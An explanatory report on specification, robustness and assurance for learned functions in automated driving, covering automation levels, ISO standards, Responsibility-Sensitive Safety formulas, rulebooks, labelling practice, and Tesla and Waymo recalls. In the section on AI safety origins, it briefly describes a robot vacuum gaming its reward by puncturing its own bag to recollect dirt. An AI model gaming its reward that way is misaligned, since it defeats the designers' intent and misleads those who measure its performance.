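# Robustness, Assurance and Specification in the Safety of Automated Driving

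## The three concepts and the learned functions they apply to

In automated driving, hardware and software do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Its most visible form today is the robotaxi, a car that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. The International Energy Agency expects the robotaxi market to reach up to three million vehicles by 2035, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). In June 2026 the United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027.

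These vehicles rely on learned functions, parts of the driving system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. A programmer can write a rule for how hard to brake at a given distance from an obstacle, but writing a rule that identifies a person in a camera image is far harder. So developers collect many images, mark the people in them, and adjust a neural network (a mathematical function with millions of tunable numbers) until its outputs match the marks. This method works well, but *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) points out that the training data determine what the network classifies as a person, without a formal specification.

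Whether such a function is safe depends on its specification, robustness and assurance. A specification states what a system should do, under which conditions, and how much error is tolerable. Robustness is the degree to which a function keeps performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its use, together with the work of establishing that confidence. Part of the literature also uses "assurance" in a second sense, which causes some confusion.

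### From sensors to steering

The classic design breaks driving into stages. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Perception uses this data to work out where the lanes run, what the signs and lights show, and the type, position and speed of each nearby object. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the vehicle, and control converts them into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

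Errors pass down this chain. If perception misses a person, the planner may choose a path that would be good on an empty road.

Learned functions can be used at any stage. In *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, Wäschle and colleagues (2022) mention networks that detect traffic signs, pedestrians and road markings after training on labelled examples, and controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high numerical reward. Sometimes ordinary code can limit what a learned function does. In their example of a friction clutch, a conventional algorithm decides how much pressure is allowed and whether the clutch may close at all, while a learned function tunes the closing for comfort and wear. They doubt that this approach would work for planning a vehicle's path, because there are too many acceptable paths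 for a simple rule to separate good ones from bad.

The alternative to the chain is end-to-end driving, in which one network takes in sensor data and outputs a path. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey, divides learned control designs into end-to-end designs and those that combine learned parts with model-based reasoning. End-to-end training is attractive because no hand-designed interface discards information. A list of objects might record a pedestrian's position and speed but omit the glance over her shoulder that shows she is about to cross. The drawback is that engineers have no intermediate output to inspect. A requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" applies to a list of detected objects, which a purely end-to-end network doesn't produce. In practice the two designs can overlap, since developers can train a single network to output detected objects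 alongside its path.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

The safety of a vehicle's learned functions depends partly on whether a person is there to catch their mistakes. The usual scale for describing the person's role comes from the engineers' association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines six levels. At Level 0 the person does all of the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver still has to watch the road. From Level 3 upward the system does the whole driving task while it is on. A Level 3 user must be ready to take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system handles emergencies itself and, if it cannot go on, brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state.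 A Level 5 system does the same without limits on where it can drive.

ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5. Its example of a Level 3 feature drives in heavy traffic on controlled-access motorways, and its Level 4 example drives within a geofenced city centre.

The levels describe who is supposed to do what, though people often misread them as grades of quality. In SAE International's example, a person who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, is still the driver, however badly they are doing the job. A level also applies only to the feature in use, so one car can change levels during a trip. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only briefly. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues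 (2026) found a mismatch between how clear the scale is and how well its various audiences understand it, but they add that a clearly better scale is hard to propose.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the more useful idea for safety arguments. It covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers designed a system to operate. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules, then in draft, would require a manufacturer to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet.

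Robustness is almost impossible to demonstrate without some boundary of this kind. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms, defines robustness as maintaining the intended level of performance "under any circumstances", and nobody can test every circumstance. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) quotes this definition and concludes that developers have to state which circumstances call for robustness and how much of it is enough. The ODD does much to define those circumstances, but it can't determine how much robustness is enough, because that is a decision about acceptable risk.

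### Where the division comes from, and two meanings of assurance

The grouping of specification, robustness and assurance comes from AI safety, which studies AI systems that behave in ways their designers did not intend. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini proposed it on 27 September 2018 in "Building safe artificial intelligence", the first post on the safety research blog of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) restates the three kinds of problem using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Specification problems are gaps between the designers' intended goal and the behaviour that training produces. A vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt, for example, may puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. Robustness problems arise when a disturbance leads to unsafe behaviour, as when the vacuum meets a vase, which was absent from its training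 data, and breaks it. Assurance problems concern understanding and controlling the machine, for example whether people can understand its control policy and switch it off safely.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* applied the scheme to cars a year after the post. Its summary splits specification into design and emergent behaviour, and robustness into preventing errors and recovering from them. It puts monitoring and enforcement under assurance.

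In 2021 Tim Rudner and Helen Toner presented the same division to policymakers in a series of briefs for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In the overview, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, robustness is about whether a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, specification is about whether its behaviour matches the designer's intentions, and assurance is about whether human operators can easily analyse and understand it.

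CSET's companion brief describes specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want. The brief's easy example is the online puzzle in which users pick the tiles of a picture that contain a traffic light. Driving is harder to specify because a vehicle also needs to know how far away the light is, whether it governs the vehicle's own lane, and whether it is a real light or a reflection in a shop window.

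In these texts, "assurance" means inspecting a system's inner workings and monitoring it. In the third brief, Rudner and Toner (2021) present interpretability, the study of how to understand the decisions of machine learning systems, as a means to assurance. A later CSET brief on clusters of AI safety research derives its categories partly from Ortega and Maini's, but replaces assurance with interpretability.

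Safety engineers use "assurance" differently, to mean justified confidence, and understanding a system's inner workings is one possible source of it. University of York's *Interpretability techniques* asks how far machine learning needs to be interpretable to provide assurance. That question would be nearly circular under the AI safety meaning, but not under the engineers' meaning, because it is possible to have understanding or confidence without the other. An engineer might understand a detector very well and conclude that it is dangerous. A large and well-chosen set of tests might also justify some confidence in a detector that nobody can interpret.

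From here on, this report uses "assurance" in the engineers' sense and says so wherever it means the AI safety sense instead. Verification is narrower. It means checking, by test or proof, that a system meets a stated requirement. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real use. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) puts the contrast as two questions, "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" Verification is only one part of assurance because a system can pass it and still leave people without good grounds for trusting the system.

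### What the vehicle safety standards cover

The car industry sorts hazards by cause. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction is a departure from the intended behaviour, such as a camera going black because of a loose connector or a braking command being delayed by a software bug. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended behaviour is safe.

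An automated vehicle's camera, cable, processor and code can all work exactly as designed while its detector misses a person in fog. This is a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of the intended design, and it is the subject of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). According to the standard's scope statement, the shortcoming can lie in the specification of what the whole vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of the electronic elements inside it. ISO acknowledges that these shortcomings could be considered systematic faults and covered by the older standard, ISO 26262, but treats them separately because the remedies differ. A mechanic can replace a loose connector, but a detector that fails in fog needs a design change or a rule that keeps the vehicle out of fog.

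ISO 21448 already includes two of the three AI safety concepts under other names. Insufficiencies of specification are specification problems. The standard's example causes of hazardous behaviour include a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or to diverse environmental conditions, with a note that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. Deliberate attacks on a vehicle's security fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

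Learned functions also fit badly into the older standard, ISO 26262, because its methods assume ordinary software. Wäschle and colleagues summarise a 2017 analysis by Rick Salay and colleagues, who concluded that machine learning could satisfy a large portion of the standard but not all of it. Some of the required techniques make sense only for programs written as step-by-step instructions, and a training set is inherently an incomplete account of what the function will encounter. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 has a similar gap. Its tables list the safety measures to apply at each required level of integrity, and *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) judges them insufficient for AI.

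ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is meant to fill the gap for road vehicles. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI elements and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. Its scope is slightly broader than that of ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on awareness of the situation around the vehicle. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance is covered by ISO/PAS 8800 but not by ISO 21448. The document has no checklist of detailed requirements because its drafters considered the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving. They concentrated instead on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Such an argument is closely related to the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The document's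 scope statement refers to a "convincing safety assurance claim", using "assurance" in the engineers' sense.

### How the ideas reached the driving literature

Researchers on automated driving did not adopt the three concepts as a set. The vocabulary was unsettled even within AI safety. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* treats verification, validity, security and control all as areas of robustness research, which makes robustness the name of the whole subject. Wäschle and colleagues, whose systematic review began from 14,996 publications, group the topics differently. They discuss robustness to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) under verification, and note that it can also count as a security topic. Value alignment, the problem of getting a system to follow its developers' intentions, is the concept closest to specification.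 They discuss it under validation and note that it can belong to AI ethics.

The review's keyword counts suggest how uneven the uptake was. Between 2015 and 2021, the number of publications on verification rose from 16 to 30, on validation from 10 to 15, on robustness from 6 to 27, and on value alignment from none to two. The value alignment figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the review deliberately excluded ethics and security, the fields under which it classifies value alignment and adversarial robustness. Still, the phrase "AI safety" appeared only 12 times. Engineers and AI safety researchers in those years could evidently describe the same faulty detector in largely different terms.

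### One crossing, three failures

An invented case shows how the three concepts apply to different parts of a single event. A driverless delivery van turns into a side street at dusk and approaches a pedestrian crossing. A woman in a wheelchair is halfway across, and a man in a dark coat has just stepped off the kerb. The van's detector misses both of them, so the planner treats the crossing as empty and maintains speed. Every sensor, cable and line of code is working as designed, so there is no malfunction for ISO 26262 to address.

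The developers specified a pedestrian detector, and their instructions to the people who labelled the training images defined a pedestrian as someone standing or walking. The detector met this specification when it missed the woman. The developers should have specified a detector of anybody who might be in the road. This is a failure of specification, and training on more images labelled by the same rule would not fix it.

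The man does fit the definition, and the detector would have found him at noon. But almost all the training images came from bright days, while the van's ODD includes dusk. This is a failure of robustness, because the developers specified the right behavior but the detector achieves it only in good light.

The remaining failure was one of assurance. It happened some months earlier, when the company approved the detector because it found 99% of the pedestrians in a set of test images. Those images came from the same sunny streets, and the labellers had followed the same rule, so the score was accurate but gave no grounds for trusting the van at dusk or near a wheelchair. This would have been a failure of assurance even if the crossing had been empty that evening.

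## Writing down how the vehicle should drive

Developers of an automated vehicle have to decide how closely it may follow the car ahead, whether it may cross a solid line to get round a stopped van, and what it should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. They would have to decide these things even if the vehicle always knew the exact position, speed and type of everything around it. The instruction "drive safely" is too vague to answer these questions. Lawmakers can rely on human readers to fill gaps with common sense, but a vehicle's planner needs a specification that a computer can evaluate many times a second.

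### The careful and competent driver

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, which the Secretary of State for Transport must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Department for Transport opened a consultation on the draft statement in June 2026. According to the consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Act gives the principles two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

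A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. The Law Commissions, which reviewed this area of law for the government, had earlier consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The 2026 draft adopts it as a minimum, and the new UN rules use almost the same phrase.

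Nobody has defined this driver precisely. When the department asked for evidence in 2025, most respondents listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly. The draft therefore consists of ten principles about behaviour. For example, a vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, adapt to the road and the weather, behave predictably, and interact safely with the emergency services.

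The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results, and because collision figures become available only after the minister has authorised the vehicle. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the trade association techUK, explains that by October 2026 the department had not yet analysed the responses to its draft, and that Parliament must approve the final version.

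An examiner sitting in the car could probably apply these principles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a definition that relies on this kind of judgement, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. But neither the principles nor this definition is much use to a programmer. Under the draft, a vehicle should "maintain safe margins" in bad weather, and the programmer needs a margin in metres.

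### A following distance derived from the duty of care

The best-known attempt to specify safe distances in metres is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, started from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted to guarantee that the vehicle never causes a crash and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by other people. They ruled out guaranteeing that it will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, cannot stop one of them from hitting it.

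They reduced this to five rules. The vehicle must not hit someone from behind, and it must not cut in recklessly. It must not take right of way that others have not given. It must be careful where it cannot see far. Finally, it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind turns into a formula. Imagine one car following another along a single lane. In the worst case that the model allows for, the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The follower takes a moment to respond, and might even be accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes, at some minimum rate, until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the two still don't touch:

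d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the follower's speed, u is the lead car's speed, t is the response time, a is the follower's maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking the follower then applies, and B is the maximum braking expected of the lead car. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before braking, the next term is its braking distance, and the last term is the lead car's braking distance.

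The formula needs to compare only the places where the cars come to rest, because in the model the lead car brakes harder than the follower. Once their speeds are equal, the lead car is always the slower of the two, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so cars that start apart and stop in the right order cannot have collided on the way.

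Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other, when the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The follower takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it covers 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s before braking. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 25 metres, so the follower must keep a gap of about 62.6 metres. If the follower can reliably brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 44.1 metres and the required gap to about 40.6 metres.

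Under RSS, the situation is dangerous whenever the gap is shorter than this, and the follower must make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than the assumed limit. After that it must brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops while the gap is still too short, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front. The car begins in a safe situation. Each time the situation becomes dangerous, the response brings the car to a safe gap or a standstill without a collision, and the same argument applies again from there.

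The rule also scales to heavy traffic, because the car can work out its proper response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This depends on choosing rules that do not conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate for that vehicle and brake for the one in front at the same time.

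### Who chooses the numbers

In the worked example, raising the assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² shortened the required gap by 22 metres. At 20 m/s, the longer gap takes about three seconds to cover and the shorter one about two. A company that wants its cars to fit into dense traffic, where other drivers fill any large space, has a reason to prefer the shorter gap. But if it assumes braking of 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4, its car is 22 metres too close. The proof is still valid, because it only covers cars that brake as hard as the model assumes.

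Assumptions about other people matter just as much. If the lead car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the follower may hit it. The follower could guard against this by assuming that the lead car can stop instantly, but in the example that increases the gap from 62.6 to 87.6 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally if every driver did this. They argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads.

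*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions with continuous motion. It proves that cars following the model do not collide longitudinally (along the lane). It then converts the model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, so the guarantee also holds for the code, and a crash in a simulation of an unproved model exposes a flaw in that model. This is verification in the sense of the previous section, and it does not show whether 4 m/s² was a sensible figure.

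*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that the original RSS proposal has equations for the motion of cars but does not express its rules in logic, which makes it impossible to derive their consequences. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. A car must avoid aggressive driving and may drive assertively. The line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what each society accepts, so here too an engineer needs a decision from outside engineering.

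IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE published in 2022, makes these decisions easier to see. It lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a safety model such as RSS must consider in common situations, for example how hard the car in front might brake or how long another driver might take to react. Developers who follow the standard must choose the values themselves. A regulator can then question the figure they chose for the lead car's braking, but two compliant vehicles could still keep very different gaps.

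### A stop sign in temporal logic

A following distance can be checked at a single instant. Many traffic rules are about the order of events, and for these engineers can use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Take the rule that a driver must stop at a stop sign before entering the junction:

G ( s → ( ¬e W h ) )

The letter s marks the moment when the vehicle begins to approach a stop sign, e means that the vehicle is in the junction, and h means that it has halted at the line. G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". W is the "weak until", which requires the condition on its left to stay true until the one on its right becomes true, or forever if that never happens. The whole formula means that whenever the vehicle begins to approach a stop sign, it stays out of the junction until it has halted at the line. The "until" is weak so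 that a vehicle that turns round and never reaches the line does not break the rule.

A computer can use this formula to check whether a recorded drive or a planned path obeys the rule. But it applies the formula exactly as written. If a programmer let s stay true during the whole approach, instead of only at its first moment, the formula would require another stop just after the car pulled away from the line, so the car could never enter a junction legally.

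Someone also has to define "halted". Speed estimates are noisy and seldom exactly zero, so a programmer will probably count the vehicle as halted once its estimated speed has stayed below a small threshold for a minimum time. How large the threshold may be is partly a legal question. In 2022 Tesla issued a recall because its software let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph.

In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" function to some users of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance feature that a human driver had to supervise. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven conditions that all had to hold for the car to roll through a junction without stopping: the driver had switched the function on; the car was approaching a junction where every road had a stop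 sign; it was travelling below 5.6 mph (about 2.5 m/s); it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction; it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists; visibility was sufficient; and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

This specification is fairly careful, although someone still has to decide what counts as "relevant" and "sufficient". Many human drivers do the same thing at an empty junction, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. Still, after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the function. The cars were following the rule as Tesla had written it, so the defect was the rule itself rather than a malfunction.

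### When two rules conflict

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a lane beside a solid line. An automated car behind the van can wait, perhaps for a long time, or cross the line. If the car's software has one rule against crossing solid lines and another against blocking traffic, both options break a rule, and a formula that returns only "true" or "false" does not help the car choose between them.

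Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" for such cases in 2019. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking. Each rule scores every possible plan by how badly the plan violates it, with zero for no violation. If the rules are fully ranked, the vehicle compares two plans on the most important rule first and moves down the list only when the plans tie. The ranking may also be partial, so developers can leave two rules unranked where neither law nor custom puts one above the other, and add an order later.

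Suppose the rules for the van are ranked with avoiding collisions first, staying on your side of a solid line second, and avoiding delay third. The car will wait for as long as the van is there, because no amount of delay can outweigh even a slight crossing of the line. If the last two rules are swapped, it will cross the line to save two seconds. A sensible driver would do neither. The developers could add a narrower rule near the top, such as one against staying behind a parked vehicle for more than 30 seconds while the opposite lane is clear. Britain's Highway Code instead makes an exception to the rule about the line, allowing drivers to cross it to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Both solutions require someone to anticipate the case.

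In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) favour describing behaviour in terms of risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. They argue that comparing risks always yields a recommended action, whereas applying a set of rules may show only that the rules conflict. A risk comparison can also account for small differences, such as a slightly longer view of the oncoming lane. However, it requires a probability for each kind of harm and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Salem and colleagues treat the acceptable level as a matter for society to negotiate and leave it out of their framework. Nobody had to state this level for older driver-assistance systems, because a human driver could always overrule them.

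A conflict of this kind led to a recall in 2025. Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its vehicles to do this, but also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which included school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

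The instruction about priority vehicles was already in place when a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. This change sometimes led the system to treat the vehicle as being in the way when it should have stayed where it was. A bad ranking can evidently go unnoticed until an update to another part of the system brings the two rules into conflict. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it corrected the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

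The violations continued. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district, which cited 19 incidents and asked the company to suspend driving when pupils travel. In a later notice, NHTSA (2026) found that most incidents reported during its first investigation had happened after the correction was complete. In November 2026 the agency opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

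At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in the preliminary findings of *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

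The right ranking does not prevent failures when the vehicle has the wrong facts, and assuming perfect perception hides such failures. Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning. A system that had learned to drive from the surrounding traffic might have done the same without asking anyone, which is one of the difficulties with learning from human examples.

### Emergency scenes

Written rules are harder to apply in emergencies, because the people in charge at the scene may direct drivers to break them. A firefighter may need a car to mount the kerb or reverse down a one-way street. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a pattern of interference with police officers and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognise or respond to flares, smoke,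 fire or traffic cones.

Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". If such scenes are an ordinary part of city driving, the requirements should cover them from the start, and a developer cannot blame failures there on bad luck. The letter does not distinguish failures to detect a hazard from failures to respond to it correctly, which would need different remedies. A car that misses a flare has a perception problem, while one that recognises an ambulance and stops in front of it may be following a rule to stop when uncertain. That rule is sensible on most streets but harmful when it leaves the car blocking an ambulance.

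Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that, by the end of July, NHTSA had opened a public docket for new guidance on emergency responders and related subjects, and legislators had introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines, coordination protocols and enforceable performance standards.

### Precise rules or an open standard

The US agency NHTSA and the British department are now diverging. NHTSA wants tests, and Morrison, quoted in Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. He also has a legal reason to want this, since NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* refers to strict objectivity requirements in the Vehicle Safety Act.

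Certainty helps other people as well as manufacturers. Critics can find fault with a precise rule before anybody is hurt, as NHTSA did with Tesla's seven conditions. Vague wording can also weaken a duty. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne object that the British draft asks vehicles to "be considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and others at risk, which seems to them a lower bar than careful and competent driving. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA calls for precision about the exceptions in particular. Its author wants manufacturers to identify when ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions and to demonstrate what the vehicle will do in each case.

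The case for an open standard is that nobody can list every situation in advance. A regulator doesn't need a specific rule about flares to conclude that a careful driver would not have driven into a fire scene. Lists of tests also encourage developers to tune a vehicle to the list. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who favour precision themselves, object to approving vehicles by scenario because a system can overfit to the scenarios it has to pass, and success in them is weak evidence about others. They also observe that the meaning of "reasonable care" changes as courts decide new cases, and a number fixed in a regulation won't change with it. techUK supports the British choice of behaviours over numerical targets and wants regulators to apply the principles flexibly. But it also asks for further guidance to clarify them, which suggests that manufacturers find the openness uncomfortable too.

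Even under an open legal standard such as careful driving, a vehicle that uses RSS needs a specific braking rate in its code, and an engineer at the company chooses it. So there is a good argument for keeping the open standard as the legal test while requiring developers to disclose the values and rankings they used to meet it. A regulator who knows that a car's code assumes braking at 6 m/s² can ask what the car does in the rain.

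## What examples and rewards leave unspecified

When engineers assume a braking rate, they have to write it into the code, where a regulator can find and question it. The software that recognises pedestrians has no comparable line defining a pedestrian. A camera image reaches the computer as millions of numbers recording the brightness of each colour at each point. A woman in a yellow jacket at noon and the same woman in a dark coat at dusk produce almost entirely different numbers. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of these numbers. If a complete definition existed, developers could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

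In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) approach the problem through formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check systems. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a precise property to check. They ask what that property would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and suspect that for some tasks nobody can write it. They would rather specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. This avoids defining a pedestrian, but the vehicle can only keep its distance from objects that its perception system detects.

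### Instances, inputs and errors

Developers write requirements for perception in ordinary words, such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres". A requirement like this does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, which images the detector will receive, or which of its errors matter.

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This definition is sensible but doesn't settle every case. Whether it covers a woman in a wheelchair depends on whether a wheelchair is a vehicle. A child on a push scooter is presumably a rider, so the detector needs another category for her. A man waiting at the kerb is not yet within the road, although the planner needs his position. A person on a poster and a reflection in a shop window are clearly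 not pedestrians, but either can produce nearly the same pixels as a real person, and the definition doesn't specify how to tell them apart from the image.

The inputs would still be incompletely specified even if everyone agreed on the definition. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables of a city street at rush hour, let alone all the ways traffic might behave. An ODD can include rain and darkness, but it won't list a man carrying a mattress or children in Halloween costumes. Czarnecki and Salay call the set of situations that developers use for training and testing "necessarily partial". Outside that set, the detector's output is whatever training happened to produce.

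A simple test score leaves the seriousness of errors unspecified, which is easy to overlook because the score already counts them. It counts a missed person ten metres ahead in the vehicle's lane the same as a missed person behind a fence. It may also count an error when the detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist. That mistake could be harmless if the vehicle brakes for both, or serious if the vehicle predicts that cyclists will keep moving along the lane. Czarnecki and Salay want developers to start from the crash risk that each wrong output creates, and to set a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each kind of situation. By their reasoning, missing a large pothole affects safety, unlike missing a slightly rough patch of road, which affects only comfort.

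### Labelling rules as the working specification

In practice the labelled data fill these gaps, whether or not anybody intended them to. Annotators draw a box round each object in an image and choose its category from a list. The network learns from these labels, not from the requirements document, so the annotators' instructions largely serve as its specification.

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) argues that developers should treat labelling instructions as a distinct kind of requirement. Data requirements usually concern properties of the dataset, such as its size, balance and completeness. A dataset could satisfy all of these even if its labels left out every person in a wheelchair.

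Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about how the industry writes instructions for annotators (*RE for AI in Practice*, 2025). One difficulty was deciding whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If some annotators label these workers as pedestrians and others don't, training pushes the network towards an intermediate score for anyone in a high-visibility vest. A threshold chosen for other reasons then determines whether the vehicle reacts.

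Another interviewee mentioned an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object, which annotators may interpret differently. If a pedestrian behind a parked car is visible only from the waist up, one annotator might end the box at the waist and another might extend it to where the feet must be. Some camera systems estimate distance by assuming that the bottom of the box is on the ground, so they would place the pedestrian farther away with the first box than with the second.

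The instructions also change during labelling. Teams add new properties and send finished batches back for correction, and one interviewee could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem. Budgets also affect labelling. One company halved its manual checks from 10% to 5% of labels, and annotators sometimes skipped difficult cases to meet their quotas. Skipping these cases removes the examples that the network most needs and for which the instructions matter most. Longer instructions may not help, since several interviewees found that complicated rules also caused mistakes.

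Sometimes the right instruction exists but never reaches the annotator. An interviewee in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) said that carmakers define requirements that may not be shared directly with suppliers. So an engineer at the carmaker could believe that the detector covers wheelchair users when they are missing from the annotators' list. These interviews are good evidence of how labelling goes wrong, but they can't show how often a bad label leads to a missed pedestrian.

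### Requirements that fall behind the software

A specification can also be right at first and become wrong when the system changes. In software, "technical debt" is the extra work that shortcuts cause later, and "requirements debt" is the part caused by incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, studied how requirements debt builds up in automotive perception. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, from 13 companies and three research institutes, for about an hour each. They sorted more than 800 passages from the interviews into themes.

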